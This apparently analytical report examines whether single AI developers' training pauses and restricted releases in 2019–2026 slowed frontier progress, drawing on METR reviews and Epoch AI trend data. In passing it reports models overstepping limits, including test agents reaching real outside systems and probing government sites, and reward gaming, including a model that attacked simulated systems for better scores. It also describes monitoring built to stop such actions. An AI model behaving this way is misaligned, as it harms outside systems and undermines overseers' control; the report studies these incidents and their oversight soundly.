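This is evidence that the margin is thin, but not that it has shrunk. METR did not compare the report with an earlier, better one, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out misalignment, so much of the criticism would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. But if safety rests mostly on what models cannot do, it will decline as they become more capable unless the safeguards improve too, and competitive pressure leaves a developer less time to improve them.

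A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had redefined its main threshold for such research a week before 15 July. The change may have been innocent, but it shows why outsiders need to check a company that both sets the threshold and decides whether its models have reached it.

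### The race to the top

Anthropic expected competition to improve safety as well as threaten it, through what it calls a "race to the top". In such a race, one company adopts a good practice, and others copy it because employees want to work for a responsible developer and customers prefer a reliable product. Governments may then turn the common practice into law.

Some developers have adopted safety measures that a competitor introduced first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within months of its first version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters against questions about biological weapons. Running these filters costs more than writing a policy, so their adoption is better evidence of a race to the top on safety.

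Anthropic shares the credit for these policies with METR, which had proposed the idea, and with governments, which asked for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and several of the twelve policies came after that.

Bad practice can spread in the same way. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI introduced its competitor clause six months later. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, since any company that thought about the race would want such a clause. Williams and Freund fear that other developers will now use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without adopting its Risk Reports.

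Law can stop some of this backsliding, but only in the practices it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents for their legal duties that are separate from their own frameworks. OpenAI (2026) says its own framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. California can make a company follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, but probably can't enforce a voluntary promise that appears only in another document.

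### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them.

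OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. OpenAI chose more evaluators than Anthropic but gave them narrower access.

OpenAI adopted a costly and potentially embarrassing practice within about two months of Anthropic, which is the best recent evidence for a race to the top. Its reasons are harder to establish, though there is little sign that customers demanded the change. OpenAI may have been responding to the prospect of regulation as much as to Anthropic. It was under scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and it announced the agreements just after Democrats who favour compulsory testing had won Congress. Leading companies had also already accepted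 the idea of safety audits in the White House accord of September.

The first results show how competition limits what outside reviewers can publish. METR wrote its October review before the new arrangement, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing. METR then had much greater access when it examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

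That reason has some merit, because publishing research methods could speed up the race. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. Either way, rivals have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence, which makes it harder for them to confirm that Anthropic is showing restraint.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR should be trusted with this role. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few people for the job. The November findings count somewhat against this doubt, since METR raised a possibility awkward for Anthropic.

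Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Amodei compared METR's evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can end their access whenever it likes, just as it withdrew its promise to pause.

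## What happened when single developers held back?

No company has publicly stopped work because a rival stopped first. The closest case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training. But each was dealing with its own incidents, and Anthropic disclosed its pause only after most of the work had resumed. The pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and the companies kept selling their existing models throughout. Rivals were more willing to copy a restricted release than a pause.

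### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI was a small research laboratory when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a piece of English prose for several fluent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It therefore published only a small version at first, with about 8% of the full model's parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

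OpenAI lost little by the delay because it had nothing to sell. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and the decision did bring it publicity. OpenAI also described the staged release as an experiment in how to publish risky work.

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a replica of the full-size GPT-2 about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. But Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also tried to rebuild the model, decided against publishing his version after talking to OpenAI.

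In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", so GPT-2 is poor evidence on whether a delay prevents harm. It does show how quickly others could copy a model at the time, but that is less relevant today because a frontier model costs far too much for two graduates to reproduce.

### The first Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to deploy the model once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, and made Claude generally available on 14 March 2023, ten to twelve months after the training.

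By then Anthropic had lost the chance to be first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within about two months. Holding Claude back may well be the most expensive act of restraint by any AI company so far, though nobody can say how much of that market Anthropic would have won. Anthropic was a young company with few staff and might have needed some of the delay anyway to build a product and find enough computing power.

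Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot did not slow OpenAI, its main rival. Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders pressed ahead with ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI had no assurance that Anthropic would wait. Google had also kept its LaMDA chatbot from general use, but it announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. This case is the best support for the race argument, because two leading developers were holding back in 2022 and one launch by a third was enough to end that.

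### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Other customers waited about two months for Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 runs without those safeguards, and Anthropic was still limiting it to partners in August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

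Anthropic presumably lost some sales, but the loss is hard to see in its accounts because its annualised revenue rose by more than half during the same spring. It may also have had other motives. The most capable models are usually expensive to run, so limiting access saves scarce computing power, and calling a model too dangerous to sell draws attention to its abilities. But the danger was not just marketing, since financial regulators took it seriously enough to summon the heads of Wall Street firms.

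OpenAI announced its own cyber model before Trump signed his testing order on 2 June, within about two months of Mythos Preview, but the announcement doesn't show that the model was as capable. By August OpenAI had Astra, which found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built a complete attack from them, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). An American rival therefore needed at most about four months to build a comparable model, and perhaps much less. The first comparable Chinese open-weight model, from Zhipu, became known in September, five months after Mythos Preview.

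OpenAI adopted a similar restriction when it prepared Astra for release. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. A developer can do this at modest cost because it can still sell access to the model's other abilities.

### OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Both this pause and the next one, in September, followed incidents in which OpenAI's models exceeded the limits of their tests or tasks and reached outside systems.

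OpenAI had a second reason to hold back in August. Astra, which had played no part in the July incident, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and the company's safety framework committed it to pausing development at that level, as Forlini points out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). So OpenAI was partly keeping an earlier promise. An official told Axios that the company had also informed the White House of the delay to Astra without being asked (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

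The company also had to consider its staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety employees had recently left, and that Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued more researchers would have gone without a pause. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter about pacing, and that some people in the industry credited it for the pauses.

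The large run restarted on 28 August. The hold had lasted at least ten days after the announcement and perhaps about five weeks in all, but its exact length is unclear because OpenAI didn't say when the run would otherwise have begun. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI cited "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, less than 0.05% of what OpenAI spent in 2025. The lost research time must have mattered more. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at the company, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). But work on customer products continued, and OpenAI released Astra in early September, about a month after slowing its release.

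The extra time seems to have improved safety somewhat. In tests based on the July incident, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and some of the improvement came from alignment work that had started long before the pause.

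Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it applied the safeguards in its latest risk report.

### Anthropic's pause in the same weeks

Yet Anthropic had probably paused some of its own training by the time it said this. On 31 August the company disclosed that for several weeks it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring the results. It had also stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own.

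Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company found the first of these incidents when it checked its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July. It used the pause to build monitoring that can block a dangerous action before the model carries it out. The suspension of training also had a specific purpose. In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that let models cheat, and the model then attacked simulated systems to get better scores. No other model it ran through the same simulations behaved as badly.

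By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of the training, while some environments waited for manual review or better monitoring. The company gave no figure for the cost. It had already spent time on related problems in the spring:

- In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards.
- In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those in use.
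- About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

The April freeze was partly for repairs, because badly organised code had caused errors in training, so only some of that delay counts as restraint.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses probably overlapped, but OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own only after most of its training had restarted. OpenAI therefore could not have been matching Anthropic's pause, and neither company could take the other's restraint into account when deciding how long to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can gain by racing in secret. Restraint, however, can't persuade a rival to slow down if the rival doesn't know about it.

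Both companies soon released new models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 around 1 September and OpenAI's Astra within about ten days. Nolan thought they were competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. OpenAI's pause did not visibly drive customers away, since Anthropic, not OpenAI, had disappointing growth that quarter. However, a training pause affects later models most, so quarterly sales may not reflect its full commercial effect.

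### OpenAI's 11-day pause in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time for 11 days. It stopped training and testing its newest models, and stopped using them internally with tools. ChatGPT and the paid developer service ran as usual, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

OpenAI paused training of its latest models on the day of a new incident, which it considered less serious than the earlier ones. Its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it about three minutes later. OpenAI paused even though the monitoring system, which it had expanded over the summer, seems to have worked. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

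Besides the 11 days, OpenAI gave up the training run in which the incident had occurred. It decided to start a new run with more work on alignment. It did not say how much computing power the old run had used, but discarding a run is a more convincing sign of restraint than postponing one.

A shortage of computing power may have made the decision to pause easier. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity. The company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A developer that pauses training can use the freed chips to serve customers, so pausing was probably a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI in September than it would have been at most other times. But the shortage was public more than a week before the pause, and the incident explains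 the timing better.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, while it was still under way, so its competitors had a chance to respond. None announced a matching pause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development that month, but his company's next disclosed delay began in November. The government was not about to make rivals stop either. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he meant to keep it there.

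### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, but it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported that month.

Moonshot's removal has no end date, and it protects an open-weight model better than a filter would. The protection is incomplete, because a user with enough skill and computing power could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

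The removal left Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking than it might have been, but still far better than its predecessor, which had scored 33% on the same test. Moonshot kept 48 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about five-sixths. It also kept its lead among open-weight developers, since no open-weight model had a higher score on Raschka's index in early December.

Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign governments and customers after the American accusations against it in July.

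Moonshot's Chinese rival Zhipu already had an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, so attackers could use that instead, as the race argument would predict. Moonshot's decision may still have denied them a more capable tool, but only if Kimi K3.1 Pro would otherwise have been better at hacking than Zhipu's model.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which quotes Amodei, Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, and better alignment, before training its next generation of models.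 Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, which sets it apart from the pauses earlier in the year.

He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly half of the 93-day lead over Chinese open-weight models that Raschka measured in December. But the delay affects a future model. Anthropic kept selling its current ones and released Fable 5.2 in November, so its customers had a new model during the delay.

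Some readers doubted that the six weeks were a real sacrifice. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Readers can't tell from the essay alone, though METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to find out.

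Anthropic also had political and financial reasons to look careful, with a new Congress about to meet and a share sale ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions.

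Anthropic also adopted a 14-day limit on using new models to build stronger ones. This was an early step towards the legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposes in the essay. Such a limit on internal deployment can set a developer back, and outsiders can't check it as easily as a launch date, because only people inside the company can see which models its researchers use.

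On the same day, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". No rival had publicly matched Anthropic's delay by early December. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argued that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its own safety problems. OpenAI's two disclosed pauses add up to 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic, although its largest run was delayed for longer.

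### Delays with other causes

Some models were delayed by technical problems, not by a decision to hold back. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. DeepSeek's R2 was late that year after the company failed to train it on Huawei chips, according to the Financial Times. Technical problems also delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5. These delays gave competitors time to catch up or pull ahead, just as a safety pause would, but they aren't evidence of whether a developer would willingly slow down.

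Restrictions that the government orders or requests are also different from a developer's voluntary restraint. On 12 June 2026 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered some Anthropic employees, so the company had to disable both models for every customer, The Next Web reported. David Sacks said that Amodei had first refused to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic replied that the reported technique had exposed only minor, known flaws. If Sacks is right, Anthropic declined to hold back and the government overruled it. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 later that month also followed a government request.

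Other delays have mixed causes. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for the second time in four weeks and asked for more time to test it. Safety explains at least part of the delay, because when OpenAI released the model on 5 August, it also published tests in which its researchers had retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could. Moonshot had released its own open model, Kimi K2, in the week of the postponement, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted, so a sceptic might suspect that OpenAI also wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison.

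Restraint is easier to tell from failure when the developer had a working model that it could have used or sold, as with GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos Preview. An unfinished training run is harder to judge, because outsiders can't know whether it would have produced a good model.

### Did any rival match a pause?

| Case | What the developer held back | For how long | Cost to the developer | What rivals did |
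|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | The full model | Almost 9 months | Little, as it had no product | Two graduates published a copy after 6 months |
| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022 | The model | 10 to 12 months | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Google followed with Bard |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | About 2 months, until Fable 5 | Some sales, during rapid growth | OpenAI announced a cyber model and later restricted Astra's hacking abilities |
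| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks, and longer for the largest run | Research time, and about a month's delay to Astra | Anthropic said it needed no pause, but halted some training over its own incidents |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training and hacking tests | Several weeks | Research time | OpenAI paused over a separate incident |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models | 11 days | Research time and one abandoned run | No rival announced a pause |
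| Moonshot, October 2026 | Cyberattack material in training | No end date | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Zhipu already had a strong open-weight hacking model |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | A later next model | OpenAI proposed shared standards, and no rival publicly matched the delay |

Rivals did copy measures that didn't require them to pause. After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both built monitoring that can interrupt a model while it works, and both now release risky abilities to selected partners first. Neither has matched the other's pause, but until November they had few real opportunities to do so. The summer pauses were largely over before the public heard of them, and OpenAI's September pause had only about six days left when it became public. Anthropic's latest delay is the first that a leading developer has announced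 with several weeks left.

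## Did restraint by one developer change the overall pace?

If one developer's restraint slowed AI progress in 2026, it was probably by only days or weeks, too little for public measures to detect. No model set a new record on Epoch AI's index between early June and mid-August, but by November the record was well above its earlier trend. The clearest delay was in customers' access to Astra, which OpenAI released about a month after deciding to slow the launch.

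### The arithmetic of a pause

Suppose the leading developer is L months ahead of its closest rival and stops improving its models for d months, while the rival keeps its speed. The pause then delays the frontier, meaning the best capability anyone has, by d or L months, whichever is smaller.

If a developer leads its rival by three months, a 1.5-month pause delays the frontier by 1.5 months. A six-month pause delays it by only three months, because the rival catches up after three months and then advances the frontier. If the developer is level with its rival or behind it, a pause does not delay the frontier.

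The relevant lead is over the closest rival in any country, which for an American company is usually another American company. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that those companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Public scores suggest an even smaller gap. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index, or about three weeks of progress at the usual 14 points a year. A pause by Anthropic that month, however long, could have delayed the public frontier by only about three weeks if OpenAI had carried on. Anthropic accepted this reasoning in a June report, which according to Fudan University's summary found that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one.

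The same calculation applies to the first Claude, because ChatGPT had given the public a similar chatbot about three and a half months before Anthropic released Claude.

In the summer of 2026 the two leaders probably paused at the same time by coincidence. The best public model from any other developer was Moonshot's Kimi K3, about four months behind Fable 5 at the usual pace of progress. That gap was much longer than the overlap between the pauses, which lasted up to two weeks, so the whole overlap could have delayed the frontier. But neither company stopped all its research, and Google may have had an unreleased model better than Kimi K3.

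### When rivals and leaders react

A rival may change its speed in response to the pause. If it moves at v times its normal speed during the pause and then returns to normal, the delay is the smaller of d and L + (1 − v)d. The table applies this formula to a leader that starts three months ahead. In the last row, the rival keeps its speed, but the leader works faster after the pause.

| What happens | Delay from a 1.5-month pause | Delay from a 6-month pause |
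|---|---|---|
| The rival keeps its speed | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| The rival slows to three-quarters | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| The rival slows to half | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| The rival speeds up by half | 1.5 months | None |
| The leader later makes up two-thirds of the lost time | 0.5 months | 2 months |

The rival's response matters a great deal for the long pause but makes no difference to the short one, because the leader resumes before the rival can catch up.

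If the leading developer holds back, rivals that depend on its releases might slow down too. Rivals can train on its models' outputs and use the models in their own research. Anthropic had planned to secretly degrade Fable 5 for researchers who used it to develop competing AI, but dropped the plan, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. Anthropic evidently thought the model's help was worth something to rivals. In his November essay, Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

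This gives a leader some influence over its rivals' speed, but only if it withholds its models. During the training pauses of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing models, so rivals could continue learning from them.

A rival might speed up instead if it saw a chance to take the lead, for example by moving staff and chips into a larger training run. No rival is known to have done this in 2026. A rival could hardly have reorganised its work in time, because the pauses were short and the companies disclosed most of them late.

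The leader's own recovery probably matters most for short pauses. The AI Futures Project has modelled Anthropic's decision to start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although he thinks this estimate is slightly low.

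The estimate is low because Anthropic did not stop its research. A training run that starts in January can use methods and chips the company acquires in November and December, so the finished model may be better than one started earlier.

Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build stronger ones. If the rule stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait recurs with each new model and interrupts the process by which one model speeds up work on the next. These estimates come from a speculative model with wide ranges, but it is plausible that a short wait before internal use would slow progress more than a longer delay to one training run.

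### Releases in 2026

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that AI seemed "sort of paused" at the frontier. He compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake.

The table lists the models that set a new record on Epoch AI's index and some other releases. The scores up to August come from data Epoch AI collected on 1 September. The November score comes from Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, and uses a later version of the index.

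| Month | New record | Other releases |
|---|---|---|
| January | None | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) |
| February | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0), Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.6) |
| March | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | GPT-5.4 Mini (149.3) |
| April | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Claude Opus 4.7 (155.9), Mythos Preview for selected partners |
| May | None | Claude Opus 4.8 (157.7), Gemini 3.5 Flash (154.4) |
| June | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Claude Sonnet 5 (155.9), GLM-5.2 (152.0) |
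| July | None | Claude Opus 5 (161.6), GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1), Kimi K3 (157.3) |
| August | None by 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash (157.1), Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) |
| September | Released after the data | Claude Fable 5.1, Astra |
| October | Released after the data | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

Releases slowed only among the leading developers. Epoch AI's data include twelve models released in July and at least five released in the first half of August. None of those August models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that paused.

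About 84 days passed between Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 around 1 September. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new record came every 53 days on average, though two gaps lasted 96 and 104 days. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year after its release in March 2023. The 84-day gap is therefore a little unusual, but it doesn't need a special explanation.

Siegler offers several explanations besides caution. The companies may have run short of computing power, or wanted to cut spending before going public. The White House was also preparing to vet new models. And Fable 5, the June record-holder, was unavailable for part of the lull because Anthropic had withdrawn it after the government intervened.

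Astra is the best candidate for a frontier model that arrived late because of restraint. If OpenAI could have launched it in early August, and if it was better than anything else on sale, customers waited up to a month longer for a model of that quality. The wait was shorter if Fable 5.1, which came out a few days before Astra, was just as good. OpenAI had Astra throughout, so its own research was probably delayed less.

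By November the companies were releasing models quickly again. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 18 November that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence" with Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on the recent Gemini 4 Carbon. A count of releases is a weak measure of capability, though, because a company can divide the same progress among more models.

### Did the trend bend?

Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of record-setting models. By 27 August the line had reached 165.0, but the record was still Fable 5's 162.5, which put the frontier about two months behind its trend.

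That shortfall was still within the normal range. Epoch AI expects nine out of ten new record models to score within a range whose lower end was 161.7 on 27 August. If no better model had appeared, the frontier would have stayed within this range until the middle of September.

Fable 5.2 then raised the record to 174, about six points above the line for mid-November and at the top of the expected range. From June to November the frontier rose at about 27 points a year, almost twice the usual rate.

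Some of this jump may come from changes to the index. Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds new models and tests, so older scores can shift. Globaia's version has GPT-4 at 122 when it came out, while the September data have it at 126. But a four-point shift in the November score would still leave Fable 5.2 above the trend.

METR's study of Anthropic is a better source for these months, because it ran from August to October and included unreleased models. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards on the company's own version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up as 1.5 to 2.8 times.

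The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. All of these estimates are above one, although the company had suspended some of its training for several weeks. But METR compares a whole year with the period before it, so a pause of a few weeks would hardly affect the result.

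METR also measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which agrees well with Epoch AI's index. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of task length, and at 14 points a year the index gains five points in 130 days.

The task-length series stops too early to show whether restraint changed the overall pace. The last model added to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was an early version of Mythos Preview, on 8 May, and every newer frontier model was still missing in October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

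The best available curve for 2026 therefore has a flat stretch in the summer and a steep rise by November. This pattern could result from companies postponing launches while continuing their research, from chance in the timing of releases, or from a real acceleration that began in the autumn.

### How large an effect could the data reveal?

Each pause was short compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to more than five months of progress. A new record model had to score roughly 3.5 points below the trend to fall below the expected range in the second half of 2026.

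The next table shows how far the frontier would fall short if every leading developer stopped or slowed at the same time. A pause by one company would have a smaller effect.

| Change to the whole frontier | Shortfall in points | Would one new record model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A halt of 11 days | 0.4 | No |
| A halt of two weeks | 0.5 | No |
| A halt of six weeks | 1.6 | No |
| A halt of three months | 3.5 | Barely |
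| Half the usual pace for six months | 3.5 | Barely |
| Half the usual pace for a year | 7 | Yes |

Several later models together could reveal a somewhat smaller shift. But record models have typically been almost a point above or below the trend line, which is nearly a month of progress, so a two-week delay would probably not be detectable even with data from several models.

Epoch AI has detected a change of pace before. The frontier advanced by 6 points a year before OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterward. That change was very large and lasted many months.

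With less data, the answer depends heavily on when the analyst assumes the change began. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tested its own models' scores for an acceleration. The pace had risen by a factor of 1.9 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. An analyst looking for a slowdown that summer could probably find one too by choosing the right dates.

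Training also takes months to show up in a released model. The models released in September were well advanced before the summer pauses, so much of the pauses' effect on later models may appear only in 2027. Anthropic's November delay can't have affected any model released so far. A company may also keep a better model private, so a lack of improvement in its public models doesn't mean that its research has stalled.

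### The missing comparison

Even with perfect measurements, estimating what would have happened without the pauses would require something to compare the pausing companies with.

Between early June and mid-August, Google's best score rose from 154.6 to 157.1, xAI's from 152.1 to 156.2, and Meta's from 152.6 to 155.2. OpenAI and Anthropic set no new record, so the others closed part of the gap. This fits the race argument, which predicts that rivals gain ground when leaders hold back.

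But the timing doesn't fit that explanation. Those models came out before or during the pauses, so their developers had already done most of the work when the pauses began. Followers also close the gap whenever the leaders go a few weeks without a major release, whatever the reason.

The pauses also affected the other developers. They can learn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, they compete for the same chips and staff, and they faced the same political pressure after the July incidents. Comparing them with the developers that paused is like running a medical trial in which the control group received some of the treatment.

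Over the same period, Claude took on more of Anthropic's model development. Anthropic rated Claude's role across 378 kinds of task, and Claude led 1% of the work in March and 26% in August, according to Globaia. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the company's acceleration, and is confident that the cause is not faster growth in training compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cited faster progress since roughly the summer as a reason to slow down. If AI was speeding up research while the pauses slowed it, progress could have accelerated overall even though the pauses worked.

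If each company recorded its internal models' scores every week, along with the exact dates and scope of any pause, an outside evaluator could see whether its progress flattened and how quickly it recovered. METR has already used such scores inside Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped show whether a pause moves resources to safety work or just postpones capabilities work.

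### What restraint can do without slowing the frontier

Restraint can be useful even if it doesn't change the pace. Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview when it limited access in April, so the restriction did not slow frontier development. But it delayed attackers' access, which gave selected defenders a head start of a few months.

Defenders seem to have used some of that time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos and signs that AI was finding them at scale. After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a repair and every user has to install it. Other AI tools may also have found some of the flaws. Still, this is more direct evidence of a benefit than the capability trends are.

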